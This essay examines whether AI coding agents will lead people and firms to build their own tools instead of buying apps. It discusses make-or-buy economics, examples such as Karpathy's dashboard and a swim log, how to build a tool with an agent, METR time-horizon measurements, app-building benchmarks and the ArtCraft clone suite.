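# Will AI agents make software apps obsolete by letting people build their own tools?

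## What an app is, why people buy apps, and the claim that they will stop

An app is a ready-made program that its maker sells or gives away to many users. Phone calendars, office payroll systems and browser-based spreadsheets are all apps. Since about 2025, AI systems that write code have been able to turn a plain description into a small working program, sometimes within an hour. Some engineers and investors conclude that people and companies will make their own programs and stop buying ready-made ones. Whether they are right depends partly on what an app consists of and what its buyers pay for.

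### The parts of an app

Even a simple app, such as a to-do list, has three parts. The interface includes the box for typing in tasks, the list itself and the checkboxes. The rules move a completed task to the bottom, bring a weekly task back on Monday, and let only the owner of a shared list delete it. The stored data consists of the tasks, with their dates and owners, and must be saved and kept the same on the user's phone and laptop. The interface is the easiest part to imagine replacing because it is the part people see. But a company that drops its payroll app also has to find another way to apply the tax rules and store years of pay records.

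The to-do list depends on a software stack, the layers a program runs on: the device and its operating system, a computer that is always on (hosting), a database that holds the tasks, and a login service that tells users apart. The app's makers write very little of this themselves and rent or borrow most of it. Their program often communicates with the rented parts through an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one program to read or change data in another. For example, a to-do list can use a calendar's API to add deadlines to someone's online calendar.

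Many vendors now run their software on their own computers and sell access to it by subscription, which is called software as a service, or SaaS. They usually charge by the seat, meaning for each user, so a firm with a hundred people on a project tracker pays for a hundred seats every month, even if some of those people rarely use it.

### Why vendors sell software ready-made

Writing a program is expensive, but copying it is nearly free. As Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) argue in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a vendor can therefore spread the cost of development over many customers, while a customer who builds for its own use cannot. Suppose a good to-do app costs a million dollars to write and sells for ten dollars per seat per month. If it has 100,000 users, development costs the vendor ten dollars per user. A firm of a hundred people would pay $12,000 a year to subscribe, whereas writing its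 own app would cost as much as about 83 years of subscription, paid in advance. So the firm subscribes, as firms have done for screen recorders, PDF editors and project boards.

The drawback of sharing the cost is that the vendor must build for all its customers at once. In the rough sketch given by a blog essay, *The Future Of Enterprise SAAS*, the typical business product has a million features, of which each customer needs ten that everyone needs and about ten others that vary between customers with very little overlap. As a result, no customer gets a program that fits, and the menus are full of features that other customers need. However, Malo and colleagues point out that a subscription also buys updates, support and a product that already works with the customer's other systems.

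Economists call the choice between producing something and buying it from a supplier the make-or-buy decision. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, traces the theory to the British economist Ronald Coase, who began work on it in the 1930s. On Coase's account, firms tend to buy what they can easily specify in a contract and make what is highly particular to them or likely to change fast. By that test, firms arguably should have been making a fair amount of their business software all along, since each firm has its own approval steps and reports, but programmers cost too much for most firms to try.

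### Coding agents and vibe coding

The recent change is the coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and revises code over many steps towards a stated goal. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A chat assistant offers advice and fragments of code that a person then has to put in place, whereas an agent edits the project's files itself, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote in a February 2026 post that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

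Karpathy also coined the term vibe coding, in February 2025. It means making software by describing what you want and accepting the AI's code without reading it closely. Many people now use the term for any programming with AI, which annoys Willison. He holds that code a person has reviewed, tested and understood is not vibe-coded, even if a model wrote every line. Karpathy said in 2025 that he rarely vibe codes fully himself and more often still looks at the code. Someone who drops a subscription may replace it with a self-built tool, meaning software that a person or organisation makes for its own use. Such a tool can be made either way, but an owner who has never read the code is in a much weaker position when the tool goes wrong.

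### The claim

Geoffrey Litt, a software researcher, made the economic argument in January 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. Litt wrote that the software industry grew up around the assumption that code is expensive, which is why a few teams write programs centrally and distribute copies. He argued that if code becomes a hundred times cheaper, the choice will often flip from buying to building.

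The invented to-do app shows which cases "often" covers. If development cost a hundredth as much, the firm of a hundred people could have its own version for $10,000, less than a year's subscription. A single user who pays $120 a year still could not justify spending that much, unless they need only a small part of the features, which is the normal case. The vendor's development cost per user would also fall, from ten dollars to ten cents, leaving it a lot of room to cut the price to keep its customers. Litt's own conclusion is more about the form software takes than about sales. He expects the app, a sealed bundle made by a team guessing at its users' needs, to matter less, and looser collections of tools that people own and can alter to take its place.

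Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models that can write software, made a similar point a year later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the interview, transcribed by *Read With Me*, he said the idea that a program's cost must be spread over millions of users "may start to be false", and imagined an app for a single meeting that would cost a few cents.

Karpathy supplied the best-known example. In February 2026 he wanted to track an eight-week exercise plan meant to lower his resting heart rate from 50 to 45 beats per minute. According to the blog gu-log, which quotes his post, he had Claude Code build a dashboard instead of looking for an app. The agent worked out on its own how to read his workouts from the treadmill maker's online service, but it mixed up metric and imperial units and matched some calendar days wrongly. Karpathy noticed the errors, told it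 to fix them, and had a working tool of about 300 lines after an hour. He concluded that no app store should carry such a tool, and that choosing from a set of separate apps "feels somehow wrong and outdated" when an agent can improvise one for a single person.

The example is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the conclusion. The job took Karpathy an hour, and he estimated that it would have taken him ten hours two years earlier. That is a tenfold saving, well short of Litt's hundredfold, and he complained that an hour was still too long. In the post, an agent produces such a tool in seconds, but this one took an hour and needed an owner who could spot bad numbers. The stored data were not his either. They came from the treadmill company's computers, and he built an interface and some rules on top.

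Zach Lloyd went further in May 2026. He spent nearly eight years at Google as principal engineer for its Docs suite and helped take Google Sheets from a five-person experiment to hundreds of millions of users. In *I spent 8 years building Google Sheets*, Lloyd (2026) reports that his current team made a working clone of Sheets in a few days. He concedes that the clone is not as good as the original but thinks it could catch up soon enough to matter. His company does use another tool it built, an interface over the API of a hiring platform it pays for. Staff now barely touch the platform's own screens. Lloyd says the platform has become a "glorified database" and doubts that the company will renew.

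From this Lloyd argues that value is moving from the interface to the data underneath, and that a "meta-app", a program that makes other programs on request, will fill the gap. He regards today's connectors between apps as a passing stage. Lloyd is the founder and chief executive of Warp, which sells the coding platform his team used to make the clone. His commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the forecast, but it gives little reason to doubt that the clone exists. His essay doesn't mention anyone at Warp giving up Google Sheets for it.

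Lloyd does not expect Stripe, which processes payments, or Spotify, which streams music, to disappear. He also exempts companies with complex business logic and those with unique data at their core. He thinks the apps at risk are interfaces on top of a database, "even a sophisticated one". A to-do list fits that description, but payroll software probably doesn't, because of its tax rules. A spreadsheet is harder to classify because its calculation rules are intricate, yet it is his opening example.

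Investors had by then reached a blunter version of the same idea. On 2 February 2026 Anthropic announced a plug-in that let its Claude Cowork assistant review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements, and within 24 hours, Kahn reports, technology stocks lost $285 billion in value. Traders called the slump the "SaaSpocalypse". Investors feared that companies would ask an AI to do the job directly, without specialised software, and also that companies would have coding agents write their own software. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, starts from the second fear and treats cost as only one of seven factors in the decision, along with others such as vendor lock-in, quality and compliance, and the organisation's own ability to build.

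Sceptics make two main replies. The first is that nobody can own every layer of their software. *Software companies buying software* (2026) describes a stack whose layers are passing one after another to outside vendors, as hosting already has, so a self-built tool still depends on bought ones. The second is that code was never the main cost. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) argues this on the grounds that years of use make software trustworthy and that upkeep never stops.

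In a March 2026 post about MenuGen, a small web app he had built a year earlier, Karpathy (2026) recalled that the hardest part by far was assembling the services around the code, such as payments, login, a database and a domain name. He hopes agents will soon do that work too, and thinks this is now just barely possible.

### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People who say that apps will become obsolete can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

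The claim that people will stop buying apps can mean that apps will disappear. So far, the number of apps on offer suggests otherwise. In *AI is killing the app economy and building its successor* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Parmy Olson reports that new releases on Apple's App Store rose by about 80 per cent earlier in 2026, as developers vibe-coded products for markets such as wellness and productivity. She also reports that some of the most promising start-ups are doing without a mobile app, which suggests the opposite. The number of releases is a weak measure, since an app can stay in a store with no users.

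They can mean that customers will buy fewer apps, because they cancel subscriptions or never take them out. Lloyd's hiring platform would be an example if his company does let the contract lapse. Karpathy's dashboard is a doubtful example, because if no vendor would ever have sold an eight-week heart-rate tracker for one man, then no vendor lost a sale when he built it, except perhaps the maker of a general fitness app he might have settled for. People could make enormous numbers of such tools without reducing vendors' sales. Karpathy's later remarks suggest something similar. In a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he said that his own demand for software was growing substantially as it became easier to get, and he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once it becomes cheaper to use.

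Or they can mean that apps will keep most of their customers but lose pricing power. Kahn cites desktop publishing as a precedent. It let any office design and print its own documents, and many expected it to put commercial printers out of business. Instead, the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, partly because the new tools made it easier to open one. The extra competition then cut margins, and the industry consolidated.

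Software customers may not need to build anything to get this effect. Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist and Nobel laureate, told Kahn that some companies might experiment with AI-built software only to use it as a threat against their vendors. Malo and colleagues likewise argue that a credible option to build changes what buying is worth before anyone cancels. This kind of obsolescence would be the hardest to see from outside, because a firm that shows its vendor a weekend prototype and gets a third off the price per seat remains a customer, and the counts of apps and customers don't change.

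## Choosing what to replace, and whether an app is needed at all

Someone who pays for a professional image editor but uses it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export the results needs only those three jobs done, not another image editor. Malo and colleagues, who give this example, therefore compare building with buying for each customer and workflow separately, since the same product can be essential to one customer and replaceable for another. A magazine's retoucher probably couldn't give up the editor, but a shop that photographs its own stock for a website probably could.

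Replacing one job takes much less building than replacing a whole app. Lloyd's clone of Google Sheets fell short of the original, but a person who keeps a household budget in a spreadsheet could make do with a table, some categories and a monthly total. It is also easy to define the job too narrowly. If the shop's web designer collects the finished pictures from a folder that the editor fills automatically, then filling the folder is part of the job. Malo and colleagues include teamwork and connections to other systems among the functions a replacement may have to supply. They also distinguish between making a program, making one good enough to rely on, and buying less as a result. A script that strips the background from one photograph achieves only the first.

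### Kinds of app, from easiest to hardest to replace

Single-purpose utilities are the easiest to replace. Recording the screen or merging PDF files involves no colleagues or long-lived records, the user can see at once whether the result is right, and a failure wastes only a few minutes. Klotz puts small internal tools, simple reporting dashboards and basic workflow automation in a similar group, and recommends that firms build these by default if they have some ability to direct and check AI-written code. He bases his ranking on economic theory and an assessment of what agents can do, and hasn't tested it against firms' actual decisions.

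Interfaces over a database come next, such as habit trackers, contact managers and the hiring platform whose screens Lloyd's staff stopped using. An agent can make the screens quickly, so the difficulty depends on where the records come from. A habit tracker's owner types them in, but a tool that shows bank transactions needs access that the bank controls. Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) are optimistic about the software industry, but in *Good news* they expect real pressure on "thin wrappers around commodity functionality", which would include some of these apps. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in software companies, so this concession is more persuasive than their forecast that the industry as a whole will benefit greatly.

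Shared team tools are harder to build than they look. Dubakov, who has worked in the productivity-tools market since 2004, writes in *Malleable software = solid bases + custom code* (2026) that once a team depends on a tool, it needs linked records, simultaneous editing, notifications, a history of changes, and permissions. He adds that a person working alone can break the tool and carry on until they are happy with it, which is much harder in a team.

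The team also has to agree to switch. Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, points out that researchers can adopt Zotero, a reference manager, one at a time, whereas a whole institution has to adopt Omeka, which publishes collections online. He ran into another difficulty when he built AcadiMeet, a scheduling app for academics, with Anthropic's Claude. Claude's questions about the users gave him a clear picture of them, but he had not listened to any actual users, and he now thinks he was designing for himself.

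A system of record holds the data an organisation treats as authoritative, such as payroll or customer accounts. Klotz expects AI to change the make-or-buy decision very little for the most critical of these systems, because they are complex, connect to many other systems and must satisfy auditors. He expects only slightly more change for standard software in regulated fields, such as healthcare records, where vendors have spent years earning certifications that a firm building its own software would have to obtain for itself. The firm would also bear the consequences of any error, since vendors of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code. But Immerman and Rodriguez think vendors of antiquated systems of record should worry if they raise prices every year, mostly because agents make it easier for customers to switch to a rival vendor.

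For the last two kinds of app, the code may be the easy part. An agent could write a basic messaging app in an afternoon, but the owner's friends would still be on the old one. Immerman and Rodriguez see the same effect in business software. Designers use Figma, a design program, and then engineers, product managers and marketers buy it because the designers work there. A customer might build a different interface to such a service, if the service allows it, but can't recreate its user base.

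Services that hold licences or rights are just as hard to replace. Programmers have been writing music players for decades, but the right to stream a large catalogue comes from contracts with record companies. Immerman and Rodriguez give the example of Stripe, which handles payments regulation across dozens of countries so that its customers don't have to. Karpathy had AI write all the code for his menu app, MenuGen, but still signed up with Stripe to charge its users.

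### Building, extending or asking

Once a user has picked a task, they can build a tool for it, change an app that already does most of it, or ask an AI assistant for the result. Building gives the most control but makes the owner responsible for storage, access and upkeep, which a vendor would otherwise handle.

Extending an app leaves those duties with the vendor. In June 2026, Apple announced that Safari users could describe an extension in plain English and have AI write it (Park, 2026, *Apple Uses AI to Let You Build Your Own Safari Extensions*). Claris, which Apple owns, is taking a similar step for small databases by letting coding agents work on FileMaker apps, so that a business can modernise an old one without starting from scratch (AppleInsider, 2026, *AI coding agents can now build & update FileMaker apps directly*).

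Researchers are also trying to use AI to modify apps whose makers never planned for it. *Interface Quilt* (2026) describes AI-generated patches that sit over an app's screens and change how it looks, how it responds or what it can do, while the original software keeps running underneath. *Injectra* (2026), which covers desktop programs that use web technology, notes that such changes don't require an agent, since a fixed sequence of request, code generation and execution can be enough.

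Dubakov favours this middle route, with about 80 per cent solid base and 20 per cent custom code. Klotz similarly suggests that large firms could keep a vendor's core for its data model and compliance work and build only the modules that set them apart. Litt (2025), in *New essay*, also holds that AI coding alone is not enough to give people the alterable tools he hopes for. In all these arrangements the customer still needs the underlying app and may keep subscribing to it.

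### Asking for the result

Asking an assistant involves the least software of the three routes. The best-known example is MenuGen, which takes a photograph of a restaurant menu and shows a picture of each dish. In *Vibe coding MenuGen* (2025), Karpathy explains that he wanted such an app and could not find one. His program used one AI model to read the dish names from the photograph and another to draw each dish from its description, then arranged the pictures on a web page. He ended the post by wondering whether the whole app could be "just a prompt".

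About a year later, in a talk to start-up founders, Karpathy described giving the photograph to Gemini, Google's AI model, and asking it to add the dishes using Google's image generator, Nano Banana. Gemini returned the same photograph with pictures drawn onto the menu. "That app shouldn't exist," he said of his own app, according to the edited transcript he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, takes from the story a general rule of asking whether the model can do the whole job before writing an app.

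The rule is sensible, but MenuGen was unusually easy to do without. By Karpathy's account, it stored no results, so refreshing the page erased them. Each diner used it alone, and a misleading picture of a dish does little harm. Gemini did not replace the login and payment system through which Karpathy sold credits at a 10 per cent markup, but diners do not need one. MenuGen was itself vibe-coded, so a person who builds a tool this year may find that next year's model makes it unnecessary too.

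Many jobs don't suit a single request and reply. Choosing a hire car, for example, means comparing prices, rules and locations, which a chat assistant tends to present in paragraphs. In *Software as Content*, Xie and Xie (2026) propose that the assistant generate an interface during the conversation and keep changing it as the user clicks. In one example, a user with a provisional licence and a dog wants a car for a one-way trip from Sydney to Melbourne for $80 to $100 a day. No rental site has a filter for provisional licences, so the agent reads the companies' policies and makes a screen with the matching offers and a cost breakdown. When the user clicks a suggestion about young-driver surcharges, the agent adds a tab comparing three companies' fees and keeps the existing tabs.

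Xie and Xie contrast this with vibe coding, in which a person must first decide to make an app and then fill the empty app with data. Here the user only asks about a car and gets a screen with the data already in it. The user can then discard the screen or save it as a template for other people, which makes it more like an app.

The evidence is thin so far. Xie and Xie walk through three scenarios on their own prototype and leave user studies for later, so they don't show whether people would prefer these screens to a rental site. In one failure they report, a user wrote about feeling "kind of lost lately" and the system produced a wellness dashboard that scored the person's emotional balance at 65 per cent. They conclude that plain conversation works better for such exchanges, and for people who can't yet say what their question is. It is still unclear how a system should recognise these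 cases in advance.

AI could hurt apps even if nobody builds their own tools. Malo and colleagues suggest that a general AI subscription might take over a writing task that once needed a separate product. The customer would then cancel that product, or never subscribe to it, without having to write, host or maintain a replacement. This change would be hard to detect because it would add no new program to any public collection of code.

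People can quickly stop using a website without building their own version of it. On Stack Overflow, a free site where programmers answer each other's questions, Malo and colleagues count 112,934 new questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. AI can't account for all of that decline, since the number had already fallen by 36.7 per cent between 2017 and 2022, and a free site is a poor guide to paid apps.

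### A swim log

Scheinfeldt's swim log is an ordinary example of the choice among the three routes. For years he recorded his training in Commit Swimming, which turned workouts typed as ordinary text into data such as total distance. Commit Analytics' App Store listing, *Commit Swimming*, compares this to typing in a Word document. Then the developer began withdrawing the version for individuals in favour of a product for coaches and teams. Swimmers are now "added by their team", according to Commit Swimming's *Swim team management software for swimmers*, so the product doesn't suit Scheinfeldt, who swims laps by himself.

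He looked for another app but found none that could read plain text. After putting up with inferior apps for a while, he asked Claude to build Swim Log. It does nearly everything the old app did, and it also records gym sessions, plans future workouts, estimates calories and shows patterns such as which days he tends to swim. He set up folders on his computer, a place to store the code and an account with a hosting service, but he didn't look at any code.

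He couldn't extend the existing app because it was disappearing. An assistant could have added up one workout on request, but he wanted a record that grows over months, so something had to store it. Building his own tool was easy partly because he types in all the data himself and is the only user. He can also check a distance against the workout he has just swum, but he can't check the calorie estimate that way.

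The case is weaker evidence of lost sales than its subtitle, "I may never buy an app again", suggests. Commit Swimming's developer had already given up customers like Scheinfeldt, and still sells the shared team product, which Scheinfeldt would find much harder to copy. Recipe Box, which he built in October 2026, holds recipes he used to keep in a notes app. Capture, from November, comes closer to real displacement because it replaced his notes app and his paper to-do journal, after he had tried Apple Notes, Google Keep, Notion and at least five others. But several of those are free, and he doesn't say that he cancelled a subscription. He also had experience with software projects before he started, which most swimmers don't.

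### A test for an app of your own

The consultancy Bain lists six indicators of how easily AI can copy a workflow in business software, among them how much of the work is visible from outside, how standard it is across an industry, how much proprietary data it needs and what regulators demand. An individual can get most of the way with simpler questions about one app:

1. What did you actually do in it last month? Write down the jobs and ignore the rest of the menu.
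2. Will you need the result, or a record of it, again? If not, try asking an assistant before you build anything.
3. Does the app already do nearly all of it? If so, look for a way to extend it.
4. Would you notice a wrong answer? If you wouldn't, be slow to replace a vendor that has had years to find its mistakes.
5. Who else uses it or relies on its records? One colleague makes building harder, and a tax authority makes it much harder.
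6. Suppose you had a perfect copy of the program, but no other users, no contracts and no data except your own. Would it still do the job? A swim log would, but a banking app would not.

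## Building the tool with a coding agent

Suppose the owner of the shop that photographs its own stock asks a coding agent for a tool that does nothing but make the pictures square, turn their backgrounds white and put them in the web designer's folder. The agent will write all the code, but the result depends heavily on how well the owner does their part at each stage.

### A build from start to finish

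The owner begins by describing the job. A request for "a photo editor" would leave the agent to guess at nearly everything, so it helps to name the input (photographs from the shop's phone), the output (1,200 pixels square, on white, with the stock number as the file name) and the destination folder. The description should also state what counts as a failure, such as a cup with its handle cropped off. Malo and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone testing whether building beats buying set the acceptance standard before the agent starts. Someone who sets it afterwards will be tempted to accept whatever the agent produced.

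Most coding agents can write a plan before they write code. Here the plan might be for a small program on the owner's computer that uses a free, open-source library to find the edges of each object, or for a web page where any of the staff can upload pictures. The owner doesn't need to know how the library works, but does need to decide who will use the tool, on which devices, and whether the photographs may go to an outside service for processing. Correcting a wrong assumption in the plan takes one sentence, but might take an hour of rewriting once the code is written.

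The agent then creates the files, downloads the libraries and writes the code, while the owner mostly grants permissions. An agent running on the owner's computer typically asks before it installs software or runs a new kind of command. If the tool relies on an outside service, the owner has to open an account there and provide an API key, a secret code that the service uses to identify which account to bill.

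The agent needs real material to test the program on, so the owner might provide thirty of last month's photographs, including difficult ones such as a white mug on a white table or a glass vase. Otherwise the agent will probably test the program on a few simple images of its own, which may well come out fine even if the program fails on harder ones.

If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again, often several times, without help. But many errors produce no message. The program can process every picture without crashing and still leave a hole in each glass vase. Karpathy's exercise dashboard ran normally while mixing up metric and imperial units. Someone who knows what the output should look like has to catch these errors. The most useful report to the agent includes the original picture, the result and a sentence about what is wrong.

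Revision usually takes several rounds. A fix for the vases can break the results for the mugs, so it helps to tell the agent to save a copy of the last good version and rerun the whole set of photographs after each change. The owner also has to decide when to stop, which can be hard when each extra feature takes only one more sentence to request.

Finally, the tool has to be moved to where people will use it, a step programmers call deployment. For one person's program, this may only mean putting an icon on the desktop. A web page for the staff needs a hosting account, an address, a login and a payment card. Karpathy had most of his trouble with MenuGen at this stage.

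### Three kinds of building product

How many of these steps the owner performs by hand depends on the product.

| Product | Where the code runs | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | Wherever the user puts it | Copies the code into place, runs it, and pastes errors back into the chat |
| Hosted app builder, such as Lovable or Replit | On the vendor's computers | Describes, checks and publishes, and keeps paying the vendor |
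| Agent working on the user's own files, such as Claude Code or Codex | On the user's computer, or on hosting that the user arranges | Sets up the folder and accounts, grants permissions, and arranges deployment |

The boundaries are loose. Chat assistants now run small programs inside the conversation, for example, and some agents can publish a web page themselves.

In Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal*, the technology journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes trying two of these approaches on the same job. He first had Claude Code take in his newsletter's whole archive so that he could ask it for things like a summary of his recent coverage of Meta's Oversight Board. It worked, but he used it less than he might have because each search meant opening the terminal (a window for typing commands), starting Claude Code, and then calling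 up the right routine.

In mid-2026 Newton rebuilt the tool with Glaze, a product from the software company Raycast for making Mac apps. Unlike programs made with a hosted builder, the finished program runs on the user's own Mac. The new version took about a day to build. It sits in his dock, runs the same kind of search, and shows his ten latest columns and the topics and people he writes about most. The Claude Code version could already answer his questions, so he mostly gained an interface, the part of an app that agents are supposed to make unnecessary.

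Starting from a ready template saved the most work. A Mac program needs a window, a menu, project settings and a way to be installed before it can do anything useful. Someone who starts with Claude Code and an empty folder has to prompt the agent to set all of this up. Glaze starts from a working app, then compiles each new version (turns the code into something the Mac can run) and installs it. Newton could also change the app while it was open, and could circle the part he meant.

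A template only covers what Mac apps have in common. Newton's third project, a contacts app to keep track of his sources, was still "half-baked" when he wrote. He was thinking through privacy and security, wasn't sure he liked his design, and was considering paying for a contact-management service instead. Of the three apps he made, he thinks only the archive has any practical use beyond what the App Store already offered, though he loves his to-do list with a superhero theme. Glaze costs $20 a month after some free credits, so someone who uses it to avoid a subscription may still end up paying for one.

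### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. Its latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who have tried the same tasks.

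The 27 hours are hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the task's length. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the agent's chance of success is *p*, the curve has the form

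log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log(*h* / *t*)

Here *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half. A 27-hour horizon therefore means the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean the agent works alone for 27 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

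"Half the time" is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an owner whose agent has failed at something several times probably shouldn't keep retrying, and may do better to split the job up or change the plan.

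The horizon is also much shorter if the owner wants a higher chance of success. For a model released in April 2026, Malo and colleagues give METR's estimates as 17.4 hours at 50 per cent success and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. The first estimate is shaky, because METR regarded anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had then. Malo and colleagues used the models released up to April to project a 40-hour horizon, a full working week, for around December 2026. At the pace METR now reports, the horizon would take about two months to grow from 27 hours to 40, so the projection looks slightly early, although METR has changed its tasks since.

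The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

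*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones.

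A bigger problem for someone building a tool is that METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its employees set than on METR's original ones. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

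In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

The size of this gap is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80 per cent success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to convert a different index into METR-style hours, so I would not rely on the exact multiples, but OpenAI's own finding also suggests that benchmarks overstate horizons on real work.

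The shop's picture tool is similar to METR's tasks, because anyone can see whether the handle is missing from a photograph. A tool that suggests which products to photograph first would be much harder to get right, even if it took less code.

### Scoring whole web apps

Vibe Code Bench, run by the evaluation company Vals AI, comes closer to what a person replacing an app would ask for. Each model receives a short specification for a web application and has up to five hours, or 1,000 turns, to build it in a prepared environment. Tests then go through the app's interface step by step. For a to-do list, a test might sign up a user, add a task, tick it off and check that it has moved. The app passes a test if at least 90 per cent of the steps succeed, and a model's score averages these results across all the apps. In October 2026, nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected from the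 leaderboard, all running on the same agent software, scored between 86.17 and 92.39 per cent.

A model can score 90 per cent without getting nine apps out of ten to work. If ten apps have twenty tests each, a model that passes 18 tests on every app scores 90 per cent, but none of its apps is fully correct. A model that makes nine perfect apps and one that won't start gets the same score, though its apps would be very different to use. Even apps with a perfect score could have faults, because a test can still earn credit when one step in ten fails, and the failed step could be the one that checks whether a stranger can delete a shared list.

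The prepared environment also handles some of the setup that an ordinary owner would have to do, and the tests don't cover security or whether the app still runs a month later. But the scores are high for programs built from a short description, and a careful owner can fix the faults they find.

SaaSBench, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in May 2026, tests agents on the harder job of building business systems with many components. Such a system might include a database, a login service, a payment provider and a program that sends emails overnight, each with its own settings and connections to the others. One wrong setting can stop the whole system even if all the code is correct. Malo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that agents still find it difficult to configure these systems and connect their parts. Models have improved since May, so the difficulty may have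 shrunk. It will matter little to the shop if its tool is one program on one computer, but a good deal more if the owner chose the web page.

### The Craft suite

The most ambitious public attempt to copy commercial apps with agents began on 30 September 2026. According to Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*, the software engineer Brandon Thomas started it out of frustration with Adobe's subscription prices and cancellation fees. By 7 October the project, called ArtCraft, had opened code repositories for twelve applications, seven of them aimed at Adobe products and the others at Microsoft Office, AutoCAD and Pro Tools. All are free and open source. Malo and colleagues examined the public record up to 12 October:

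| App | Aimed at | Lines of code | Commits | Project's own estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | 443,000 | 1,616 | 45% |
| LightCraft | Lightroom | 209,000 | 1,938 | 61% |
| FilmCraft | Premiere Pro | 372,000 | 1,756 | 56% |
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | 371,000 | 2,201 | 62% |
| EffectCraft | After Effects | 320,000 | 1,306 | 45% |
| DesignCraft | InDesign | 123,000 | 494 | 47% |
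| PdfCraft | Acrobat Pro | 195,000 | 825 | 49% |
| WordCraft | Word | 155,000 | 302 | 60% |
| GridCraft | Excel | 114,000 | 599 | 50% |
| DeckCraft | PowerPoint | 111,000 | 62 | 55% |
| CADCraft | AutoCAD | 146,000 | 356 | 38% |
| SoundCraft | Pro Tools | 73,000 | 305 | 40% |

In 12 days of public history, the project reached 11,760 commits (saved batches of changes) and about 2.6 million lines. Some repositories contain commits from before their creation date, so part of the work may have started earlier. At least 61 per cent of the commits credit an AI system, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Each app's repository includes instructions for agents to work on their own and ask a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords.

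People also did a lot of the work. Malo and colleagues count 2,075 outsiders who reported problems or made requests and 876 who proposed changes to the code. The release files had more than 4.1 million downloads, but that total includes automatic updates, so the number of users is unknown.

The developers guess that their median app is 50 per cent ready for real work. Their ratings don't track the amount of code well. PhotoCraft is rated lower than DeckCraft despite having four times as many lines of code and 26 times as many commits, possibly because Photoshop is a bigger program to copy than PowerPoint. The share of automated check runs that succeeded ranged from 47 per cent for GridCraft to 87 per cent for VectorCraft.

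Reviewers who tried the suite in mid-October reached a similar verdict. Creative Bloq found it easy to install and remarkably small, at up to about 50 megabytes per app compared with gigabytes for the originals, but not ready to replace Photoshop or Premiere. Thomas says the same. Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, reported that PhotoCraft could handle real image editing, VectorCraft ordinary drawing jobs, and PdfCraft everyday PDF tasks. The faults included uneven speed, missing professional features, unreliable exchange of files with other programs, and functions that seem finished in a simple demonstration but not in further use. The suite also raises a legal question. The project describes its work as "clean-room", meaning that it copied what the originals do without using their code, but press reports have questioned the term.

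By 16 October the project's suite had thirteen apps, according to Luis A. (2026) in *Un clon de Photoshop gratis y de código abierto*. In late October ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps* listed the thirteenth as FigCraft, for interface design, offered installers for every app, and invited visitors to suggest what to rebuild next. It labelled PhotoCraft, PdfCraft and FigCraft "early alpha", meaning at the first testable stage, and the other ten "in development", so the project had evidently been adding apps faster than it finished them.

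### From a fast build to a dependable replacement

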